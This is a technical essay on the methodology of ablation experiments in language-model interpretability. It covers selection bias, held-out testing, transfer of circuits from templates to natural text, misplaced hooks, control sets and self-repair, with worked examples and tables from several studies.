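| The fitting of the experimenter's tools | Replacement values or dictionaries that contain information about the test examples | Compute means, constants and sparse autoencoders on separate text |
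| The model's own training | Mistaking recall of a memorised passage for a general ability | Test on text written after the training data was collected |

Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee meeting the others. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of leaderboards for language models, points out that rankings remain biased even when no model has seen the test questions, because sorting by score favours lucky models as well as capable ones. Rankings of attention heads have the same bias, even on text that the model never saw in training.

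The harm from fitting tools on the test examples depends on the tool. If a mean over n test prompts includes the prompt under study, mean ablation removes only 1 − 1/n of that prompt's deviation from the other prompts. The ablation is 14% too weak with seven prompts and about 1% too weak with 80. Trained constants are a greater risk, because fitting one for each of thousands of components can overfit the test prompts.

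### How selection inflates an effect

Suppose a researcher ablates each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, no head has any true effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05 nats. The researcher then reports the head with the largest estimate. The largest of 144 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.6 standard errors above the mean:

expected largest estimate ≈ 2.6 × 0.05 = 0.13 nats

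The usual 95% interval around 0.13 runs from 0.03 to 0.23, so the head appears to matter. In 97% of such experiments, the top head's interval would lie entirely above zero. Reporting the ten best heads instead would not solve the problem, because their estimates would still average just under 0.10 nats. This is the winner's curse, which *SOTA or Luck?* traces to a 1971 study of auctions for oil leases, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the oil.

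A held-out set removes the bias because its sampling errors did not affect which head was chosen. If the researcher measures that head on new examples, the expected estimate is zero, which is the head's true effect.

When heads do have real effects, the estimates still shrink on held-out data. If the true effects and the errors both follow normal distributions centred on zero, then on average

held-out estimate = discovery estimate × (variance of true effects) / (variance of true effects + standard error²)

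If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.05 nats and the discovery estimates have a standard error of the same size, a head estimated at 0.20 nats on the discovery set will average 0.10 nats on held-out examples. With a hundred times as many discovery examples, the standard error would fall to 0.005 nats and the held-out average would be 99% of the discovery estimate. A drop between the two sets is therefore normal after a small discovery experiment and does not mean that the effect has failed to generalise.

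*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) notes that splitting the sample prevents the winner's curse only if the estimates are unbiased. Running the ablation on held-out examples satisfies this condition. Gradient approximations such as edge attribution patching may not, because if they exaggerate a connection's effect on one half of the data, they will probably exaggerate it on the other half too.

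The split should also separate whole documents or templates, because effects within one document or template are correlated.

*ObserverBench* (2026) used separate sets of prompts to select and test heads that retrieve a value from the prompt. It ranked 784 heads by how much more they attended to the right value than to distractors, then ablated only the top 32 on a second set of prompts. Testing fewer heads reduces the inflation that comes from picking the largest estimates. If no head had an effect, the largest of 784 estimates would average about 3.2 standard errors above zero, and the largest of 32 about 2.1. *ObserverBench* then chose eight heads by the lower end of each effect's bootstrap interval, which ranks noisier estimates lower. On 256 further prompts, ablating these eight lowered the right answer's margin much more than ablating matched controls did.

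The steps were fixed before the last test. This matters because a held-out set no longer provides an independent test once its results influence which heads are selected. If a researcher sees a disappointing result, swaps two heads and tests again on the same prompts, those prompts have become part of the discovery set.

A report should also record how the heads were actually selected. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) found that rerunning its selection procedure as described recovered only 3 of the 10 heads stored for a Qwen model. The stored set came from an earlier labelling method and a different reference layer. A held-out test would still give an unbiased estimate for those ten heads, but readers could not use the description to find the corresponding heads in another model.

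### What each kind of text shows

Templates isolate a behaviour. Every important token in a name prompt has a known role, so *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses separate mean activations for each template. Matched counterfactuals are also easy to write for templates, whereas ordinary passages seldom allow either method.

A drawback of templates is that they may test something the model rarely does. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia 1B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After template openings such as "The guard near the doctors", the correct verb had a mean log-loss of 4.05 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 1.7%. After openings taken from Wikipedia, it was 2.08 nats, or 12.5%. The templates therefore test a choice between two verbs to which the model assigns low probability.

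Natural text can reveal functions that nobody thought to write prompts for. Gould and colleagues used lists of numbers, days, months and letters to identify successor heads. They then mean-ablated one such head in Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages of 512 tokens. Predicting the next item in a sequence accounted for only 38% of the head's reduction in loss. The head also helped predict items beyond the next one in a sequence, and it helped with acronyms, such as "AP" after "access points (", which a test on ordered lists alone would have missed.

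The passages came from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, so they were not held out from training. Memorisation is unlikely to explain why the model completes "14- and" with "15", but it could contribute to the acronym completions, because many of the acronyms are names of real organisations.

Ordinary text also shows whether a specialised component has other uses. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a small model on children's stories mixed with prompts that state a secret code and later ask for it. Four heads in the first layer attended strongly to the code. The table shows the effects of zeroing heads in that layer.

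| Heads zeroed | Accuracy on code prompts | Log-loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.706 |
| The four selected heads | 15.1% | 1.823 |
| Four matched controls | 84.7% | 1.802 |
| A random set | 83.1% | 1.754 |
| All 16 heads | 12.9% | 3.963 |

Xu concludes that the four heads mostly retrieve codes and do little general language modelling. The prompts support the claim about codes, but removing the four heads also raised log-loss on ordinary text by 0.117 nats, compared with 0.096 and 0.048 for the control sets. The four heads therefore contribute at least as much to ordinary prediction as their neighbours do.

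### Finding relevant positions in a corpus

To measure a behaviour in natural text, an experimenter first has to find the tokens where it should occur. The rule for selecting them, as for any class of tokens, should depend only on the text, not on the ablation result.

When a token recurs, induction heads attend to the token that followed it last time and raise that token's probability. For example, if "Mr Smith" appears earlier in a passage, they make "Smith" more likely after a second "Mr". Xu tested these heads on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using only the positions where the correct next token had already appeared in the passage.

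This rule does not use the ablation result, but many of the repeated tokens will be words such as "the", which a model can predict without copying. The rule also leaves out positions where copying would suggest the wrong token because the correct one has not appeared before, such as a second "Mr" followed by a new name, "Jones".

An alternative is to keep every position where the current token has occurred before, whatever comes next. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that copying is right at 40% of these positions, where ablating the heads raises log-loss by 0.30 nats, and wrong at the other 60%, where it lowers log-loss by 0.10 nats. The net effect is an average increase of 0.06 nats. An experimenter who looked only at the positions where copying is right would report an increase five times as large. Both figures are useful, but only the net effect shows how much the heads help overall when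 a token recurs.

### Effects that carried over

Xu found the induction heads on 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B appeared once and A appeared again at the end. In OLMoE, four heads gave B at least 50 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. Zeroing these heads lowered accuracy on the sequences from 4.8% to zero. At the selected positions in OpenWebText, zeroing them reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as zeroing random heads in the same layers, and reduced the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much.

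The result is good evidence that the heads also matter on real text, but we can infer little from it about how much. Xu reports neither the effects behind the ratios nor the number of positions. On the random sequences, ablating the same four heads did only 1.4 times as much damage as ablating the controls (4.8 points against 3.5). Such ratios depend heavily on which random heads the experimenter draws as controls. When Xu drew eight further control sets for a larger group of heads in OLMoE, accuracy after ablation ranged from 3.9% to 15.6%.

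Yao and colleagues provide more detail. They found their circuit, 18 neurons and one attention head, on 400 pairs of template sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They scored it by the agreement gap, the average log-odds of the right verb over the wrong one:

necessity = (intact gap − gap with the circuit mean-ablated) / intact gap

sufficiency = (intact gap − gap with the circuit's values from the partner sentence) / (intact gap − partner's gap)

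A sufficiency of 100% means that replacing the circuit's values changes the verb as much as changing the subject itself.

| Test sentences | Pairs | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same template, new pairs | 192 | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 192 | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 192 | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard" | 32 | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 80 | 73% | 82% |
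| Original template with an adverb | 192 | – | 42% |

On the Wikipedia sentences, ablation reduced the gap from 4.29 to about 1.16, which lowers the typical odds in favour of the right verb from 73:1 to about 3:1. Sufficiency also stayed above 80% for subjects and verbs that had not appeared in the discovery set.

In the Wikipedia test, 39 of the 40 sentences with plural subjects have a prepositional phrase right after the subject, as in "The walls of the nave are". The discovery template has the same structure, so the test mainly shows that the circuit works with real vocabulary and longer phrases. The sentences with relative clauses are artificial but are a better test of new structures.

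These sentences were probably not held out from training either, because the Pile includes Wikipedia. The model preferred the right verb by 4.29 nats in the original sentences and by 3.75 nats in the partners the researchers wrote by hand. The difference could arise because the model memorized the originals or because the originals read more naturally.

The test with an adverb showed a limit of the circuit. In "The guard near the doctors often", the intact model preferred the right verb by 3.70 nats, slightly more than without the adverb. Giving the circuit its values from the partner sentence lowered this preference to 0.56 nats but didn't reverse it. Much of the information about number must therefore have reached the verb from outside the circuit. In the original template, the model predicts the verb right after a noun, and part of the circuit may depend on that. Natural sentences chosen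 to resemble a template leave out the same constructions that the template does. None of the 40 Wikipedia sentences with plural subjects has an adverb before the verb, so they could not have revealed this problem.

### Effects that did not carry over

A circuit can fail even on prompts from its own task. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. For each task, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of replacement values and resample-ablated everything outside the circuit. One task was to predict the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function.

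| Circuit | Mean KL divergence (nats) | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The name circuit did worst when the object in the sentence was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that components outside the circuit become active in such contexts. The years circuit did better, and its most probable answer matched the full model's even in the ten worst cases.

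Searching for the worst cases is also a form of selection. Ten prompt pairs chosen from a million will show some pattern by chance, so a hypothesis about romantic objects needs testing on new prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso offer further evidence for this hypothesis, but their prompts used only eight objects. A high percentile can be estimated more reliably than a maximum. They calculate that with 1,282 independent examples, the sample's 96th percentile has a 95% chance of being at or above the true 95th percentile. Their million pairs are not independent, because each prompt appears in 1,000 of them.

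The mean divergence of 5.15 nats is very large, but part of it may come from the replacement values. The original tests changed only the names, but here the replacement prompt could also have a different place and object, so components outside the circuit supplied more false information. The experiment shows that the circuit does not reproduce the model under this stricter test, but it does not show how much of the divergence comes from components missing from the circuit.

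Changing the form of a task can make a circuit fail completely. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found seven pairs of task variants in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. Three pairs compared the usual name task with a version with letter labels, in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama. A researcher who tested only names could easily have described the circuit as a general mechanism for identifying the recipient.

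Rewording alone can have a much smaller effect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that rate sentences. In one comparison, circuits for the original and reworded instructions had an overlap (Jaccard index) of 75%, while circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by only 65–70%. Rewording the instruction therefore changed the circuit no more than resampling the data did.

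Correctly predicting when a model will fail can be evidence for a proposed circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which first described the name circuit, used the circuit to design prompts that should confuse the model. The circuit picks the right name partly by detecting that the other name occurs twice, so the researchers wrote passages that repeated both names. They acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

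### What a failure to transfer can mean

Suppose ablating a head raises log-loss by 0.30 nats on template prompts. A much smaller estimate on natural text could have several causes, and the confidence interval helps distinguish them. In the table below, the effect has a standard deviation of 1 nat at relevant positions, and all positions are independent.

| Estimate on natural text | 95% interval | Interpretation |
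|---|---|---|
| 0.003 nats over 43,000 tokens of all kinds | 0.002 to 0.004 | Dilution, if about 1% of tokens are relevant |
| 0.15 nats at 100 relevant positions | −0.05 to 0.35 | Low power: the effect could be zero or as large as on the templates |
| 0.05 nats at 2,500 relevant positions | 0.01 to 0.09 | A much smaller effect than on the templates |

Only the last result is a clear failure to transfer, and even then the experimenter should check that the intact model performs the behaviour at those positions. If it does not, ablating the head has little to disrupt. If it does, the head's mechanism may be specific to the templates, or other components may supply the same information or compensate for the ablated head on natural text.

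To look for another mechanism, the experimenter can repeat the search on half of the natural examples and test both the old and the new components on the other half. If only the new components work on that other half, the model probably uses separate mechanisms for the two kinds of text. Bayat Makou and colleagues used two-rule models, which showed a clear separation, as a positive control. On a scale where 1 is full transfer and 0 is none, the circuits in these models scored 0.999 within a rule and −0.056 between rules. Transfer between circuits for rare and common words scored 0.81 to 0.99.

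## How does one know that the effect belongs to the part removed?

To credit an effect to one part of a model, an experimenter has to check that the code altered only that part, and that altering comparable parts does less damage. An ablation can fail either check and still give a large, precise and repeatable effect. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ran both checks on GPT-2 small.

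### A slice that is not a head

Each attention layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers per token. The layer puts these side by side in a row of 768 numbers, then multiplies the row by a matrix, the output projection, to get the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. The first 64 numbers in the row come from the first head alone, but after the multiplication every number is a weighted sum of numbers from all 12 heads.

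Researchers usually ablate with a hook, a function that runs at a chosen point in the model and can change the values there. It is easy to attach a hook to the output of the whole attention layer, but that output comes after the projection that combines the heads. Zeroing its first 64 numbers therefore removes all 12 heads' contributions to those 64 channels and leaves the first head's contribution to the other 704.

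Suppose a layer has two heads that each produce one number, A = 2 and B = 1, and the projection computes

channel 1 = A + 3B

channel 2 = 2A − B

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5 | 3 |
| Head A zeroed before the projection | 3 | −1 |
| Channel 1 zeroed after the projection | 0 | 3 |

The last row shows what happens when the experimenter means to remove head A but misplaces the hook. The hook deletes B's contribution to channel 1 and keeps A's contribution to channel 2.

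Huang found this mistake in existing code and measured how much it matters. The test prompts contain four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the right continuation is the fourth word. On 100 such prompts, Huang ablated all 144 heads with each hook. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared none. The correlation is the stronger evidence, because two unrelated lists of five heads out of 144 would share none 84% of the time. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the two lists again shared no heads.

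The effects measured with the two hooks differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head. This is about a sixth of the effect of the five most important heads, 0.412 nats, although Huang calls them comparable. The difference is still serious for ordinary heads, since the mean effect over all heads is about 0.03 nats.

### Tests on the code

Researchers cannot detect a misplaced hook from the results alone, because it still changes the model's output and gives the same answer every time. Huang reran the whole analysis and got identical result files, but a rerun with the wrong hook would also have matched. Testing new prompts would probably not expose the error either, because the wrong intervention can also have stable effects.

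Huang therefore tested the hooks directly, on a small model, before running the experiment. The tests check that

- the correct hook sets the chosen head's slice of the projection's input to zero and changes nothing else in that input;
- removing the hook restores the original output exactly;
- the misplaced hook changes the logits but leaves the projection's input untouched.

Checking the projection's input reveals the misplaced hook, which testing only for a change in the logits would miss. Checking that the output returns to normal after the ablation reveals a hook left attached, which would carry its ablation into every later one.

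An attention layer's output is a sum with one term per head, so another test is whether removing a head subtracts exactly that head's term from the output. In the example, A contributes 2 to channel 1 and 4 to channel 2. Zeroing A before the projection changes the channels by −2 and −4, as it should, while the misplaced hook changes them by −5 and 0.

### Five heads against a thousand random sets

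Using the correct hook, Huang picked the five heads whose removal raised log-loss most on 100 prompts, then measured their effects on 100 other prompts to avoid selection bias. Huang used log-loss rather than accuracy because the intact model scored 99.5% on the copying task but 0% on the arithmetic comparison task, where accuracy could not fall.

Three of the five heads were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. Huang compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads from anywhere in the model, and with another 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set but included none of the selected heads.

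| Heads | Mean effect on copying (nats) | Middle 90% of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.412 | – |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random, same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No control set reached 0.412 nats, so the p-value was 0.001 in both comparisons, the lowest that 1,000 draws allow.

The p-value is weaker evidence than it appears. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects out of 144 and drew every control from the same 144, so no control set could beat the selected heads on the prompts used to choose them. The heads ranked almost identically on the held-out prompts (rank correlation 0.974), so the selected heads were nearly certain to beat the controls there too. The top five of almost any stable ranking would get the same p-value. The size of the gap is more informative. Ablating the selected heads has about 14 times the effect of ablating random heads and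 8 times the effect of ablating other heads from the same layers.

Each figure in the table is also an average of five single-head effects. Huang did not remove the five heads together, so the comparison does not measure their combined effect.

### The same heads on an unrelated task

To test whether the heads matter for copying in particular, Huang measured their effects on sums of two numbers between 1 and 20. The average effect on arithmetic was 0.273 nats, two thirds of the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, and about 8% of random sets showed a difference at least as large (p = 0.078).

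Huang then repeated the procedure with 500 examples per task, after committing to report the result. Removing the selected heads still affected copying more than removing either kind of control, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). The evidence for specificity is therefore good in DistilGPT2 but poor in the other model.

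More examples do not necessarily lower this kind of p-value. Control sets give different results partly because heads differ, and extra examples cannot remove that variation. The evidence was weaker in the larger run because the difference was smaller.

Arithmetic is also an awkward comparison, because GPT-2 small answered none of the sums correctly. A rise in log-loss on the sums can hardly reflect damage to an ability to add. It may reflect damage to something more basic, such as the tendency to predict a number after an equals sign. A task that the intact model performs well would be a better test.

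The study covers two small models from one family, uses a single split of the prompts and tests only zero ablation. The restriction to zero ablation matters most for the four selected heads in the first two layers, because all later layers receive their output and may depend on its constant part. Huang does not claim that the five heads carry out the copying.

### What each control rules out

The controls are not interchangeable, because each one tests a different rival explanation for the effect.

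| Control | Rival explanation | How to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Random parts | Removing this many parts of any kind does the damage | Ablate the same number of parts, chosen at random |
| Parts from the same layers | Parts at this depth matter more in general | Take the same number from each layer |
| Disturbance of equal size | Any change this large would do the damage | Change the activations by the same amount in another direction |
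| Unrelated task | The part supports everything the model does | Repeat the ablation on other tasks |

Huang used all of these except equal size. To match size, an experimenter can record the length of the vector the ablation removes at each token, then add a different vector of the same length to the residual stream at that token.

A substitute that changes the stream in a random direction is a weak control. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of only 1/√768, or 3.6%, with any given direction, so a random change of length 10 would move the stream by about 0.36 along a direction that some later head reads. A stricter control takes the vectors that other heads in the same layer write and rescales them to the required length, since later layers are more likely to use those directions.

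### Removing more of the model

The gap between the effects of removing selected parts and random parts can depend heavily on how many parts the experimenter removes. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Several of the phenomena involve agreement, such as that between a subject and its verb. For each phenomenon, the researchers selected the units (individual numbers in the residual stream) whose size differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They zeroed these units and tested whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence of a new pair the higher probability.

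| Share of units zeroed | Accuracy lost, selected units (points) | Accuracy lost, random units (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

Zeroing the selected units does more than five times as much damage as zeroing random ones at the 0.5% level, but only 1.2 times as much at 5%. Zeroing 5% of the stream at every layer harms the model whichever units one picks, and the larger selection also includes units that respond less to the grammar. An experimenter who tested only the 5% level, without the random control, would have seen a loss of 15 points and might have attributed all of it to grammar.

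The average at 1% also combines very different losses across models. Gemma lost 20.9 points and DeepSeek lost 0.8. Without Gemma and Mistral, the mean loss is 3.9 points.

When Kryvosheieva and colleagues set units to a mean instead of zero at the 1% level, scores fell by 7.88 points for selected units and 5.82 for random units. They used one overall average for every unit, whereas mean ablation usually uses each unit's own average. In five of the seven models the overall average is almost zero, so the results are nearly the same as with zero ablation. Most of the extra damage from random units, compared with zeroing them, therefore probably comes from the other two models, GPT-2 XL and Gemma, where the overall average may be far from a given unit's normal value.

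These controls match the selected units in number but not in layer. In a related search over the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers, the units for subject–verb agreement clustered in the final layers, while those for some other phenomena clustered in the early layers. The selected units' advantage over random units could therefore come partly from their depth.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used a control matched by layer. The study examined a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters and 1,920 attention heads. Some of these, called "receiver heads", concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences of the model's written reasoning. To test whether receiver heads matter for the answer, the researchers ablated them on 32 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. For every receiver head ablated, the researchers removed another head from the same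 layer in the control condition, because receiver heads are more common in late layers.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 receiver heads or 128 control heads made no significant difference. When the researchers removed 512, more than a quarter of the model's heads, the gap between the two conditions was 9.6 points (p = 0.02). The gap grew as they removed more heads, whereas with the grammar units it shrank between 1% and 5%. But removing the 512 control heads lowered the score by 26.8 points, almost three quarters of the 36.4 points lost without the receiver heads, so most of the damage would have followed from removing that many heads from those layers.

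Bogdan and colleagues, unlike Huang, chose the heads by their attention patterns and not by the harm from removing them, so the design did not guarantee that removing them would do more harm than removing the controls. The result is less certain because they tried three numbers of heads, and a p-value of 0.02 is borderline after correction for three tests. The controls add further uncertainty because most heads in some late layers were receiver heads, so the control had to reuse some of them. This overlap would tend to shrink the gap. The other control heads in those layers were those with the least concentrated attention, which are not a random sample.

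Another check was whether ablation had merely kept the model from finishing its answers. Excluding the unfinished answers gave 29% and 39%, about the same gap. The experiment did not include an unrelated task, so the heads may matter for any long text and not only for reasoning.

### Circuits that damage every task

Removing a set of components can damage performance on a task far more than removing a random set, even when the components have no special connection to that task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this by removing the circuit for one task and measuring accuracy on the others. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, questions about coloured objects, and two sets of school science questions.

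For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They then zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 held-out prompts. Their control was a random set from outside the circuit, meant to match it in size and in its mix of attention heads and feed-forward layers. They scored

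necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

specificity gap = (accuracy lost without the task's own circuit) − (mean accuracy lost without each of the other five circuits)

The researchers also measured consistency, the share of a single prompt's important components that belong to the task's circuit. They did all of this twice, once with whole heads and feed-forward layers as the components and once with single neurons. The table gives the results for EAP-IG, the gradient-based method of estimating importance.

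| | Heads and layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 36.1 points |

Removing a circuit of heads and layers reduced accuracy much more than removing the control set, but removing another task's circuit reduced it by almost exactly the same amount. With a second method of estimating importance, the gaps were 5.4 points for heads and layers and 26.8 points for neurons. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few of the same neurons appeared across prompts, so such a circuit is little evidence of how the model handles the task in general.

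The specificity was low because the circuits overlapped. Circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for circuits that the two methods found for the same task. In Gemma 2 2B, the logic and name tasks had identical circuits. All six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B shared 14 feed-forward layers and three attention heads. One of these heads sent most of its attention to the token that marks the start of the text, whatever the task.

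These circuits also include a large part of the model. The addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 of the model's feed-forward layers. A control drawn from outside that circuit can't contain any, so the circuit's necessity score probably compares the loss of feed-forward layers with the loss of attention heads. The specificity gap does not use that control, but it has a different problem. If removing either of two circuits leaves the model barely working, both removals will lower accuracy by about the same amount.

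Smaller sets of components gave some evidence of specialisation. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. In a separate test with stricter circuits, they removed only the components that one task's circuit did not share with another's. For addition, accuracy fell by 95% on the task itself and by 25% on the others. For the other five tasks, removing the unshared components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

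Sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons, except on addition, where consistency was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. On the name task, neither the recurring neurons nor the recurring latents were necessary for the right answer. Removing the 256 latents that recurred across name prompts left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own most important latents lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. The researchers conclude that the recurring latents represent the wording of the template, and that the latents that pick out the name vary between prompts. But each prompt's own set had at least 1,000 latents, about four times as many as the shared set, so the comparison needs a control with equal numbers of latents.

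### Heads that damage one task

Other researchers have found attention heads that look much more specialised. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched six Llama and Qwen models for the heads that matter most for mathematics, code, swearing and rhyming. They ablated many random groups of heads and used a regression to estimate how much each head contributes. Zeroing the top five mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by 40.6 points, but lowered the average over four general benchmarks by 1.0 point.

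This does not necessarily contradict the results for circuits. Removing five heads out of 1,024 is a far smaller intervention than removing dozens of components that include most of the feed-forward layers. Bair and colleagues also set aside what they call universal heads, which harm many tasks at once when removed, before they measured specificity. Zeroing one such head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered mathematics scores by 81 points, code by 63 and the general benchmarks by 38, and the model began to repeat itself. A search that used mathematics alone could have ranked this head among the most important for mathematics, because its general effect is visible only when other tasks are tested. The specificity that Bair and colleagues report therefore describes the heads that remained after this filter.

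The format of the comparison task matters as well as its subject. GSM8K requires a long written solution, while the general benchmarks ask the model to choose between given answers, so a head needed for writing at length could look like a mathematics head. Removing the heads found on GSM8K also lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on a second mathematics test, which scores the probability of the given answer to a short calculation. This is evidence against the writing explanation. Both of the study's code tests require the model to write a program, so they cannot distinguish code heads from writing heads in this way.

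In two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced accuracy to chance on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Accuracy also fell to chance on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge in a very similar format, while three general benchmarks were unaffected. Bair and colleagues suggest that the head supports the multiple-choice format rather than hazardous knowledge. Without the MMLU result, the three unaffected benchmarks would have suggested that the head was specific to hazardous knowledge.

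## Which conclusions do small and large effects support?

A small ablation effect shows that the model can do without the ablated part when the rest of the model is intact. A large effect shows that the output depends on that part working normally. Researchers often also infer that a part with no effect plays no role in the behaviour, or that a part with a large effect carries out the behaviour. Either inference can be wrong even when the estimate is precise and the code removed exactly the intended part.

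### Two heads that can each do the job

Suppose a model must output one of two names, and attention heads A and B each raise the correct name's logit by 4 relative to the wrong name's. Nothing else in the model favours either name.

| Heads removed | Lead of the right name (logits) | Probability of the right name | Log-loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 |
| A or B | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
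| Both | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |

Removing either head alone raises log-loss by less than 0.02 nats and changes no answers, but removing both reduces accuracy to chance. An experimenter who ablated the heads one at a time and measured log-loss or accuracy would conclude that neither head matters.

The logit difference would have revealed both heads here, because removing either one lowers it by 4. It would not help if B added nothing while A was working and added its 4 logits only when A's output was missing. The logit difference would then be 4 in the intact model and still 4 after removing either head.

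Joint ablation exposes both kinds of redundancy, but the experimenter has to know which parts to remove together. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Researchers therefore usually ablate one part and look for later parts whose output changes.

### How later layers offset the damage

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure how much later parts compensate (self-repair) by comparing the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit:

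self-repair = change in logit − change in direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 logits directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3 logits.

*The Hydra Effect* studied self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablated one. It used a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. When an attention layer was ablated, both later attention layers and late feed-forward layers compensated. The late feed-forward layers normally lower the logit of the most probable token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The developers trained this model without dropout, so training a model to cope with missing activations cannot be the only cause of self-repair.

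Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in single heads and on ordinary text. They ablated heads in several models, from Pythia-160M to Llama 7B, and examined the 2% of tokens on which each head contributed most. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. On average it was incomplete, but it varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original contribution, so that removing the head improved the prediction. Because of this variation, an experimenter cannot recover a head's contribution by dividing the measured effect by a constant, such as 0.3 for 70% self-repair.

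Some self-repair involves no other component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, and dividing by the smaller scale S′ enlarges whatever remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct contribution is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. Ablating one head of Pythia-160M that shows the effect clearly shrank the scale on 91% of the examined tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation.

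However, rescaling also enlarges the logits of rival tokens. If the closest rival has a logit of 13, the right token leads by 2 before the ablation. After the ablation, the lead is 1.50 without rescaling and 1.02 × 1.5 = 1.53 with it. Rescaling therefore adds 0.29 to the right token's logit but only 0.03 to its lead, so measuring raw logits will tend to show more self-repair than measuring leads.

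### Self-repair in larger and newer models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split self-repair into its sources. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name in prompts like the one about John and Mary. Then they measured the fall in the right name's lead over the wrong one:

fall in lead = contribution removed − release − backup − normalisation

"Release" comes from heads that normally suppress a name the model is about to predict. When the prediction is weaker, they suppress it less. "Backup" is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from release, 0.51 from backup and 0.14 from normalisation.

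Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. They matched the amount of contribution removed from each model, because the same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed (logits) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair from all sources | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Change in the right name's lead | +0.05 | −0.38 |
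| Push against the right name in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |

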